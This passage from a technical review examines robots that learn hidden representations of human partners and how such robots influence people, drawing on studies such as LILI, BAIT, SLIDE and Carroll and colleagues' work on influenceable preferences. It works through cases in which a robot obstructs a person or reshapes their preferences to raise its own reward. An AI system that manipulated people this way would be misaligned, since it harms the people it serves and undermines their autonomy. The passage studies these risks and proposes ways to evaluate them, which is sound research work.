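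This seems less hopeless in practice. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so they must already share assumptions of this kind. Most designers would dismiss the backwards planner immediately. Ordinary cases, such as a person who copies the robot or has a tired arm, are harder because several sensible explanations fit.

All of these results concern observers who can see what the person does, but LILI's robot sees less. Skalse and colleagues prove that anything computed from an ambiguous source is at least as ambiguous as the source. In the tower task, the robot's rewards are computed from its own positions and the person's choices, so they can't reveal more about what the person wants than the choices would.

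### Separating three reasons for taking orange

Designers can often tell the ordinary explanations apart by changing the situation. Suppose the person in the tower task takes orange for one of three reasons, which are equally likely at first: they like it, they are accommodating the robot, or it is easy to reach. In ordinary play, the robot keeps taking orange and the orange block is nearby, so each reason predicts that the person will take orange with probability 0.9. Each reason therefore keeps a probability of one third, however many times the person takes orange.

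The robot now takes green. An accommodating person would take orange next time with probability 0.1, while a person acting for either of the other two reasons would still take it with probability 0.9. If the person takes orange anyway, accommodation becomes unlikely. Someone then moves the orange block out of easy reach, while the robot keeps taking green. A person who chooses the easier block would now also take orange with probability 0.1.

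| What the person does | Liking | Accommodation | Ease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes orange in ordinary play, any number of times | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Takes orange after the robot took green | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| Takes orange again after someone moves it out of easy reach | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

We therefore learn more from two well-chosen changes than from a thousand rounds of ordinary play. If the person had instead left orange after the robot took green, accommodation would have risen to 0.82, which would have been just as informative.

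However, the figure of 0.89 depends on which reasons the designers include. They could add habit, which predicts that the person will keep taking orange in all three situations. If all four reasons start out equally likely, liking and habit each have a probability of 0.47 after the same observations. To tell them apart, the designers would need a task in which the person has no habit yet, such as choosing among coloured cups.

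Moving the block can also show how strong a preference is. Suppose the person chooses equally often between a green block 10 centimetres away and an orange one 30 centimetres away. Under the Boltzmann rule, options chosen equally often have the same value, whatever β is, so this person's preference for orange offsets 20 centimetres of extra reach. A tired person would probably accept less extra distance, so the designers should repeat the measurement after a rest before treating the result as a lasting preference.

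### A test procedure

The same approach works for a learned vector. The designers first freeze the encoder so it can't adjust to the tests. They then fit a small model, here called a reader, that turns the vector into a ranking of outcomes. They should fit the reader on data from one group of people and test it on data from another. LILI and RILI don't include a reader, because their policies turn the vector directly into movements.

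| Test | Result expected from a preference estimate | Result expected from a predictive state |
|---|---|---|
| Change the robot's policy | The ranking stays the same | The ranking follows the robot's choices |
| Change the effort required | The ranking of finished towers stays the same | The ranking follows the layout of the table |
| Move to a new task | The person's own vector predicts their choices better than someone else's does | Someone else's vector works equally well |
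| Probe the vector | The probe identifies liked colours in any position | The probe succeeds only when colour and position go together |
| Ask the person | The ranking matches their comparisons | The ranking matches only their past choices |

A vector that fails one test may still contain preferences, since the reader may be inaccurate or the person may have changed their mind. Passing several tests is better evidence that a vector contains preferences than passing one very well.

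#### Changing the robot's policy

Kleine Büning and colleagues provide a theoretical reason for this test. In one of their examples, a person walks through a maze towards a destination that the robot doesn't know, and the robot decides which doors to unlock. Each set of open doors creates a new maze. If the person keeps heading for the same corner by different routes, the corner is probably what they want. The researchers show that the robot can learn the reward efficiently when its policies change the results of the person's actions enough. When they estimated the reward from a single maze, the estimate varied with the maze they used.

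Their model assumes that the person and the robot share one reward function and that the person sees the robot's policy before responding, but people at a table rarely know what the robot will do. The shared reward also means that accommodation isn't a separate motive, because whatever helps the robot helps the person too.

*Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) allows the robot and its partner to want different things, as a car and a pedestrian at a crossing do. The robot repeatedly interacts with its partner and fits a separate reward function for the partner, choosing the one that makes the observed behaviour most probable. It then adjusts its own policy and collects new interactions. This method tries to learn what the partner wants much more directly than LILI does, but the robot has to see the partner's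 actions. Mao and colleagues prove how quickly the algorithm converges, but not that it converges to the partner's true reward, since several reward functions may fit the same interactions.

Parekh and Losey's tower study happened to include a small version of this test, since the same people took the middle block more often with LILI than with RILI. If these choices showed a preference for the middle block, people's preferences must have changed with the robot.

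A person whose choices follow the robot's may still be acting on a preference, such as wanting the robot to succeed. The designers could check this by telling the person that, for the next few rounds, matching the robot's choices won't affect whether it succeeds. A person who copied only to help should then stop.

#### Changing the effort or the task

*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a learner that chooses new environments to identify a person's reward function as quickly as possible. It also warns that methods trained in a single environment can fail after slight changes in how actions work. In the tower task, the designers could shuffle the blocks before every round. This is better than moving only the orange block, because the person may take a single obvious change as a hint to choose something else.

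In the new task, the robot's reward should depend on a different feature of the person's behaviour. For instance, the person might choose a colour for the robot to paint a finished tower. A vector that encodes only the position of the next block would then be useless, but one that encodes the person's liking for orange would still help.

A method can transfer well mainly because its features suit the task, as in Nemlekar and colleagues' airplane assembly study, even if it has learned little about the individual. To check for this, the designers should also swap the vectors between people. If predictions are just as good after the swap, the vector probably contains nothing personal that matters in the new task.

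#### Probing the vector

A probe is a simple model that tries to predict a known fact about the partner from the vector. Zintgraf and colleagues used one to identify which kind of partner MeLIBA was playing with. Probing for a preference needs more care, because the probe can succeed by using behaviour that only correlates with the preference. Suppose the orange block was at 30 centimetres in 80% of the rounds. A probe could label every choice of the block at 30 as "orange" and be right 80% of the time, even if the vector contained only positions. Shuffling the blocks between rounds would prevent this by removing the link between position and colour.

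A successful probe doesn't show that the robot uses the information. The designers can test whether it does by giving the policy the vector of someone with a different favourite colour but the same expected block position. If the robot's movements don't change, its policy is ignoring the preference, at least in that situation.

#### Asking the person

Comparisons can remove some of the ambiguity in choices. Skalse and colleagues show that, under the Boltzmann rule and with unlimited data, comparisons between short pieces of behaviour determine the reward of everything that can happen in the environment. This works partly because people are inconsistent. Perfectly consistent answers would reveal only the order of a person's preferences, but if the person prefers orange to green 90% of the time and orange to purple only 60% of the time, the percentages also show how large the differences in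 value are.

The result requires many repeated answers with exactly the right kind of inconsistency, so a short questionnaire isn't enough. It also covers only what can happen in that environment. Comparisons are still a useful check because they have different weaknesses from choices. Variational preference learning, which trains its user code on comparisons, should pass this test more easily than LILI.

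If the ranking and the person's answers disagree, either could be wrong, since people may say what they think the experimenter wants to hear. The designers could then check the results of the other tests.

No published study appears to have run all five tests on a vector that a robot learned from its own rewards. The tests would take time, although several can share a session. For example, shuffling the blocks while the robot varies its choices changes both the effort and the robot's policy.

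### How Mun and colleagues checked BAIT

Mun and colleagues' evaluation of BAIT shows how hard it is to check a latent variable against real people. The researchers could compare the robot's estimates with the true states of simulated drivers because they had programmed those states. They didn't know the true states of the 30 people in their user study, so they calculated reference values, or pseudo-labels, from the recorded driving.

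The actions alone were not enough. Because φ acts only through z, any value of φ explains the driving equally well if z stays the same. Mun and colleagues acknowledge that fitting the actions is "insufficient to uniquely recover the latent hierarchy". They therefore chose the values of z and φ that minimise

Σₜ [ −log P(aₜ | sₜ, zₜ) + λ₁ · ‖zₜ − target(φₜ)‖² + λ₂ · (φₜ − bₜ)² + smoothness ]

The first term fits the weights to the driver's actions. The second pulls them towards the weights that the model predicts for a driver with belief φₜ. The third pulls φₜ towards bₜ, an estimate of the driver's belief based on the cars' positions, and the smoothness term penalizes sudden changes.

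The robot's filter relies on the same choice rule, link between belief and weights, and use of the cars' positions. The comparison therefore shows whether the live filter comes close to the estimate that similar assumptions would give from the whole recording. This is useful for checking the software, but both estimates could be wrong about the driver in the same way.

The results across BAIT's three versions suggest that the shared assumptions matter:

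| Average error | Simulated drivers, compared with their true states | Real drivers, compared with the pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|
| Weights z (squared error) | 0.04–0.09 | 0.01–0.02 |
| Belief φ (squared error) | 0.04–0.05 | 0.02–0.05 |
| Predicted movement over five steps | 0.51–0.53 | 0.55–0.58 |

The filter's weight estimates for real people were closer to the pseudo-labels than its estimates for simulated drivers were to their true weights, yet its five-step predictions of movement were slightly worse for real people. The most likely explanation is that the pseudo-labels were easier to match because they came from much the same model as the filter's estimates. The simulated drivers also followed rules that the filter didn't include, such as suddenly becoming aggressive, which would have made their weights harder to track.

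The movement predictions are the more independent check because they don't depend on the pseudo-labels. BAIT predicts real drivers about as well as simulated ones over a few steps. But a model can predict movements well with the wrong mixture of belief and preference, as the driver who weighted collisions at 150 illustrates.

Mun and colleagues' survey apparently didn't ask participants whether they expected the car to yield or how much they minded waiting. Asking drivers before each merge whether they expected the car to yield would have measured φ directly, if imperfectly. The researchers could also have told drivers, truthfully, in some rounds that the car would yield. If the estimated weight on safety then fell while drivers said they cared just as much about avoiding a crash, z would reflect their expectations as well as their preferences.

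## Judging whether influence serves the partner

In their unified framework, Sagheb and colleagues call a robot's policy influential if it raises the robot's expected reward and changes the person's policy. They include the reward condition because people change their behaviour around robots in many ways, not all of them meaningful. But the definition leaves out the person's reward, though the framework has a symbol for it. A robot that helps someone finish sooner and a robot that gets in their way until they give up can therefore both count as influential.

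If the robot and the person share one reward function, any influence that benefits the robot also benefits the person. But the framework also covers partners who compete with the robot or only partly share its goals.

### When the robot gains and the person loses

Suppose the person in the tower task has two blocks left. The robot earns 1.0 if they take the near one and 0.6 if they take the far one. The person values the far block at 1.0 and the near one at 0.5, so they would normally take the far one. If the robot parks its gripper in front of the far block, that block becomes awkward to reach and its value to the person drops to 0.4, so they take the near one instead.

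| | Robot's reward | Person's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Robot stays out of the way | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Robot obstructs the far block | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Steering raises the robot's reward by 0.4 and lowers the person's by 0.5. A model trained only on the robot's rewards, like LILI's or RILI's, cannot detect that loss. While the gripper is in the way, the robot gets the same record from this person as from someone who prefers the near block. In its earlier records, this person's choices of the far block appear only as rounds in which the robot earned 0.6 instead of 1.0.

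The designers could add the person's payoff to the robot's objective with a weight w. The robot would then obstruct the far block only if 0.4 is more than 0.5w, so any weight above 0.8 would stop it. However, the robot would have to estimate the person's preferences to calculate that payoff. If it used choices made while its gripper was in the way, and its choice model ignored the gripper, it would infer that the person preferred the near block. The added term would then encourage the obstruction.

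Real people faced a similar conflict in Sagheb and colleagues' driving studies. The researchers describe the car's aim as keeping drivers at a safe speed, but its reward doesn't specify a safe speed. The reward increased the slower people drove, and would have been even higher if they had reversed.

Participants lost points because the full model slowed them down, but at the intersection it also prevented some collisions, each of which carried a 100-point penalty. Sagheb and colleagues don't report participants' total scores, so it is unclear whether people did worse overall at the intersection. On the highway, they probably did worse with the full model than with the noisy car, which had about as many collisions but slowed them less.

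### When the robot can change what people want

Obstructing a block changes how easy it is to reach, but a system might also change what people like. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that a system that tries to satisfy people can have an incentive to influence them even when it has no competing goal of its own.

Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP) adds a cognitive state θ to an ordinary MDP. It includes anything that affects how the person evaluates outcomes, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change both the situation and θ:

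T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. These rewards are the person's evaluations, unlike R(s, z) in LILI, which is the robot's reward. Sagheb and colleagues describe the changing reward function as the person's latent strategy, which doesn't clearly separate what someone wants from how they act.

If one policy is best under every θ the person could reach, the system should follow it. Otherwise, the designers have to decide whether to use the person's evaluation from before θ changes or after.

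Suppose the person again values the far block at 1.0 and the near one at 0.5. Once the robot has got them to take the near block, they get used to it and value it at 1.4 from then on. A robot that wants to satisfy them over three rounds could leave them with the far block or steer them to the near one:

| Preferences used to judge all three rounds | Far block each time | Near block each time |
|---|---|---|
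| Those the person has in each round | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Those the person has at the end | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| Those the person had at the start | 3.0 | 1.5 |

Judging each round by the preferences the person has in that round favours steering here. Over two rounds it would favour not steering, because the total would be 2.0 without steering and 1.9 with it. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for systems with two possible reward functions and a one-way change between them. If the person's long-run average reward would be higher after the change, this objective favours causing the change once the system plans far enough ahead.

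Using the person's final preferences makes steering them even more attractive, because the system can ignore what they thought beforehand. In the example, steering would be worthwhile after a single round.

Serving people's initial preferences can trap them, even though it seems safer. If someone arrives used to the near block and would gradually return to the far one, the robot would try to prevent that change. This objective can even lead people away from the preferences it is meant to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, although he would hate the life. A system that serves his initial ambition encourages him to become a poet and keeps him at it, however miserable he is.

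They compare five other objectives, which have similar problems:

| Objective | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Natural shifts | Uses the preferences the person would have had without the system | Can't help people improve on those preferences, and may still steer them |
| Constrained real-time | Uses current preferences, but forbids any change in how they develop | Often allows only inaction |
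| Myopic | Looks one step ahead | Can still favour influence with a quick payoff, such as clickbait |
| Privileged | Uses one set of preferences chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Allows only policies that every reachable set of preferences rates at least as highly as inaction, and picks one that can't be improved for one set without making it worse for another | Often allows only inaction |

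The myopic objective resembles LILI's no-influence variant in considering only the current interaction, although that variant maximises the robot's reward. It has a similar weakness, because obstructing the far block brings a benefit within one interaction, so a robot trained this way could still learn to do it.

ParetoUD rules out steering the person to the near block, because that scores 1.5 under their original preferences, while inaction scores 3.0. ParetoUD would allow the robot to move both blocks slightly closer, which the person would welcome before and after any change in taste. Carroll and colleagues consider this condition too strict for many tasks, since almost anything the system does will be undesirable under some set of preferences.

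The mathematics alone can't determine whether a change in preferences is good. The person in the example might have discovered an advantage of the near block, or they might have given up on the far one. Carroll and colleagues make the same point by interpreting one formal model through different stories, some of which make the influence seem desirable. They do not think this makes assistance hopeless, since people regularly help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of changing preferences.

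Their analysis assumes that the designers know every reward function and can define inaction. Inaction is hard to define for a robot arm, which can affect someone's choice just by being parked in front of a block.

### Why some influence is desirable

People and robots that share a space can't avoid influencing each other. When the robot reaches for a block, the person has to reach around the robot or wait. A car designed never to affect anyone else's driving might never merge in heavy traffic. Carroll and colleagues argue that leaving influence out of a model doesn't prevent the influence and makes harmful effects harder to anticipate.

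Influence can also protect people, as the lower number of collisions at the intersection suggests. Some systems are designed to influence people. A therapy robot, for example, may ask a patient for more effort than they would choose at that moment, to help them make the recovery they want.

Teaching is a particularly clear case because designers can check it against something other than the robot's reward. In Tian and colleagues' method, the robot corrects the user's expectations about the arm, which should help the user control it for any task. But the same method could make a user's beliefs less accurate if the designers chose a different target.

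### Steering only when there is a safe way out

Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy (2024), in *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games*, limit influence by requiring the robot to keep a safe backup action. Their method, SLIDE, treats the task as a game in which the robot tries to reach a target without ever entering a failure state, such as a collision, while an opponent tries to stop it. The value of a state x is

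V(x) = max{ g(x), min{ l(x), min_R max_H V(x⁺) } }

Here l(x) is zero or negative at the target, g(x) is positive in a failure state, and x⁺ is the next state. The robot chooses its action to minimize V, and the opponent chooses the person's action to maximize it. If V(x) is zero or negative, the robot can reach the target safely whatever the opponent does.

A robot that prepares for everything a person could physically do will be very cautious, so SLIDE considers only the actions that a learned model finds reasonably likely given the robot's own plan. On average, this narrowed the range of human control inputs it considered from 20 to about 8, compared with about 12.5 for a model that ignored the robot's plan. When the simulated person was changing their goal, the two ranges were much closer, at about 13 and 14. SLIDE also includes the robot's belief in the state, so the robot can plan for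 how its uncertainty will change.

Pandya and colleagues tested this in simulation with two arms reaching for two mugs and two bottles. The simulated person wanted a different kind of object from the robot, and changed their goal if the robot seemed to be going for the same kind. Over 1,000 trials per method, the results included:

| Robot | Collisions | Reached an object | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
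| No safety method | 28.5% | 71.5% | 3.5 s |
| Prepares for any human action | 1.4% | 97.0% | 2.6 s |
| Predicts the person but ignores its own influence | 1.5% | 98.0% | 2.5 s |
| SLIDE | 1.9% | 98.1% | 1.9 s |

SLIDE was the fastest robot. It collided slightly more often than the two cautious robots, but the difference could easily be due to chance. With a stubborn person who never changed their goal, it collided in 1.8% of trials. In one of these trials, it tried to steer the person towards another object, then backed off and chose a different one itself. With a person who always went for the object the robot seemed to want, it collided in 3.8% of trials.

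The remaining collisions show the limits of the guarantee. It holds only if the person's actions stay within the predicted range, and SLIDE's neural networks only approximate the solution to the game.

In the 2025 version of the paper, Pandya and colleagues specify that by "safety" they mean physical safety, and the results are the same. In one trial, the simulated person is heading for the blue bottle, but the robot goes for it and the person takes the yellow mug instead. The method counts this as a success because nobody collides and the robot finishes quickly. A real person might have wanted the bottle, but the study doesn't measure the person's payoff.

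In his doctoral thesis, *Influence-Aware Safety for Human-Robot Interaction*, Pandya (2025) aims for robots that influence people intentionally and positively. He covers single interactions and leaves repeated ones to future work, so the thesis doesn't address gradual changes in people's habits or preferences.

### What an evaluator can require

In *Responsible Personalisation*, Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026) list manipulation and the erosion of people's autonomy among the main risks of robots that adapt to individual users. They argue that a physical body can increase the risk of manipulation, since some studies have found robots more persuasive than computers. In healthcare, for instance, people followed instructions from a robot more readily than from a tablet, though studies of trust have had mixed results.

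Andriella and colleagues also ask when guidance becomes manipulation. To help answer that for a particular robot, an evaluator could require measuring the person's own payoff, comparing the robot with one that doesn't steer people, disclosing the influence, letting people refuse it, and following up with them after the robot has gone.

The evaluator should record what people want before they meet the robot and again afterwards, then judge the robot's behaviour by both sets of preferences. If both favour it over the behaviour of a robot that doesn't try to influence them, the influence passes a practical version of Carroll and colleagues' test. Some studies have measured part of how people fare. Sagheb and colleagues recorded drivers' progress and collisions in a driving game, Tian and colleagues measured how well people controlled a robot arm, and Mun and colleagues also asked about trust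 and comfort. But the experimenters set the participants' goals, so progress in the game may not reflect what those people would want on a real road.

To tell how much a robot's influence harms or benefits a person, an evaluator needs to compare it with a robot that doesn't try to influence them. Tian and colleagues' participants used the robot arm with and without teaching, and Nikolaidis and colleagues compared their adaptive table-carrying robot with one that had learned people's preferences. Xie and colleagues had a suitable control, a version of LILI that doesn't influence its partner, but they tested influence only on simulated and robotic partners. In Sagheb and colleagues' larger driving study, all three cars tried to slow people down, so none could serve as this comparison. Participants' scores from about five minutes of practice beforehand, apparently without the autonomous car,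 could have served as a rough baseline.

*Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework for organisations, includes telling users when a system's outputs are meant to influence them. An evaluator could test the effect of this disclosure by explaining the robot's objective to half the participants and seeing whether the robot still influences them. If it doesn't, the influence depended on people not knowing the objective. Sagheb and colleagues' drone would probably do badly on this test, since its objective rewarded it for keeping people unsure of its aims. Nikolaidis and colleagues' talking robot told people which way to turn the table, and they all changed direction. This is closer to open persuasion, although an instruction doesn't fully explain the reason for it.

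**Refusal.** In the tower task, the person could press a button that makes the robot move its gripper away from the far block. Nikolaidis and colleagues' adaptive robot also lets people refuse, because it goes along with those who hold out, but they first have to put up with a table that won't move. Consent is harder to arrange on a road, where other drivers never agreed to take part and can't easily leave. Even people who choose to use a robot may not understand what they are accepting, a problem that *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025) examines for social robots. In *SHAPE*, Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn (2023) look to journalism, advertising and research on human subjects for ways to govern algorithms that influence people. Research on human subjects offers a useful model, since participants normally consent beforehand and can withdraw at any time.

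After the robot has gone, the evaluator should check which block people choose and whether they still value the far one. People's tastes can change anyway, so the study also needs a comparison group that never worked with the robot. Sagheb and colleagues warn that cars that repeatedly merge in front of people may make them more aggressive drivers. If so, some of the harm could fall on other road users long after the encounter. Their study didn't test for this, and none of the robot studies discussed here appears to have checked on people after the robot was removed. Nikolaidis and colleagues' hallway experiment comes closest. Some people expected the robot to give way in the hallway because it had done so over the table, but they were still working with the same robot.
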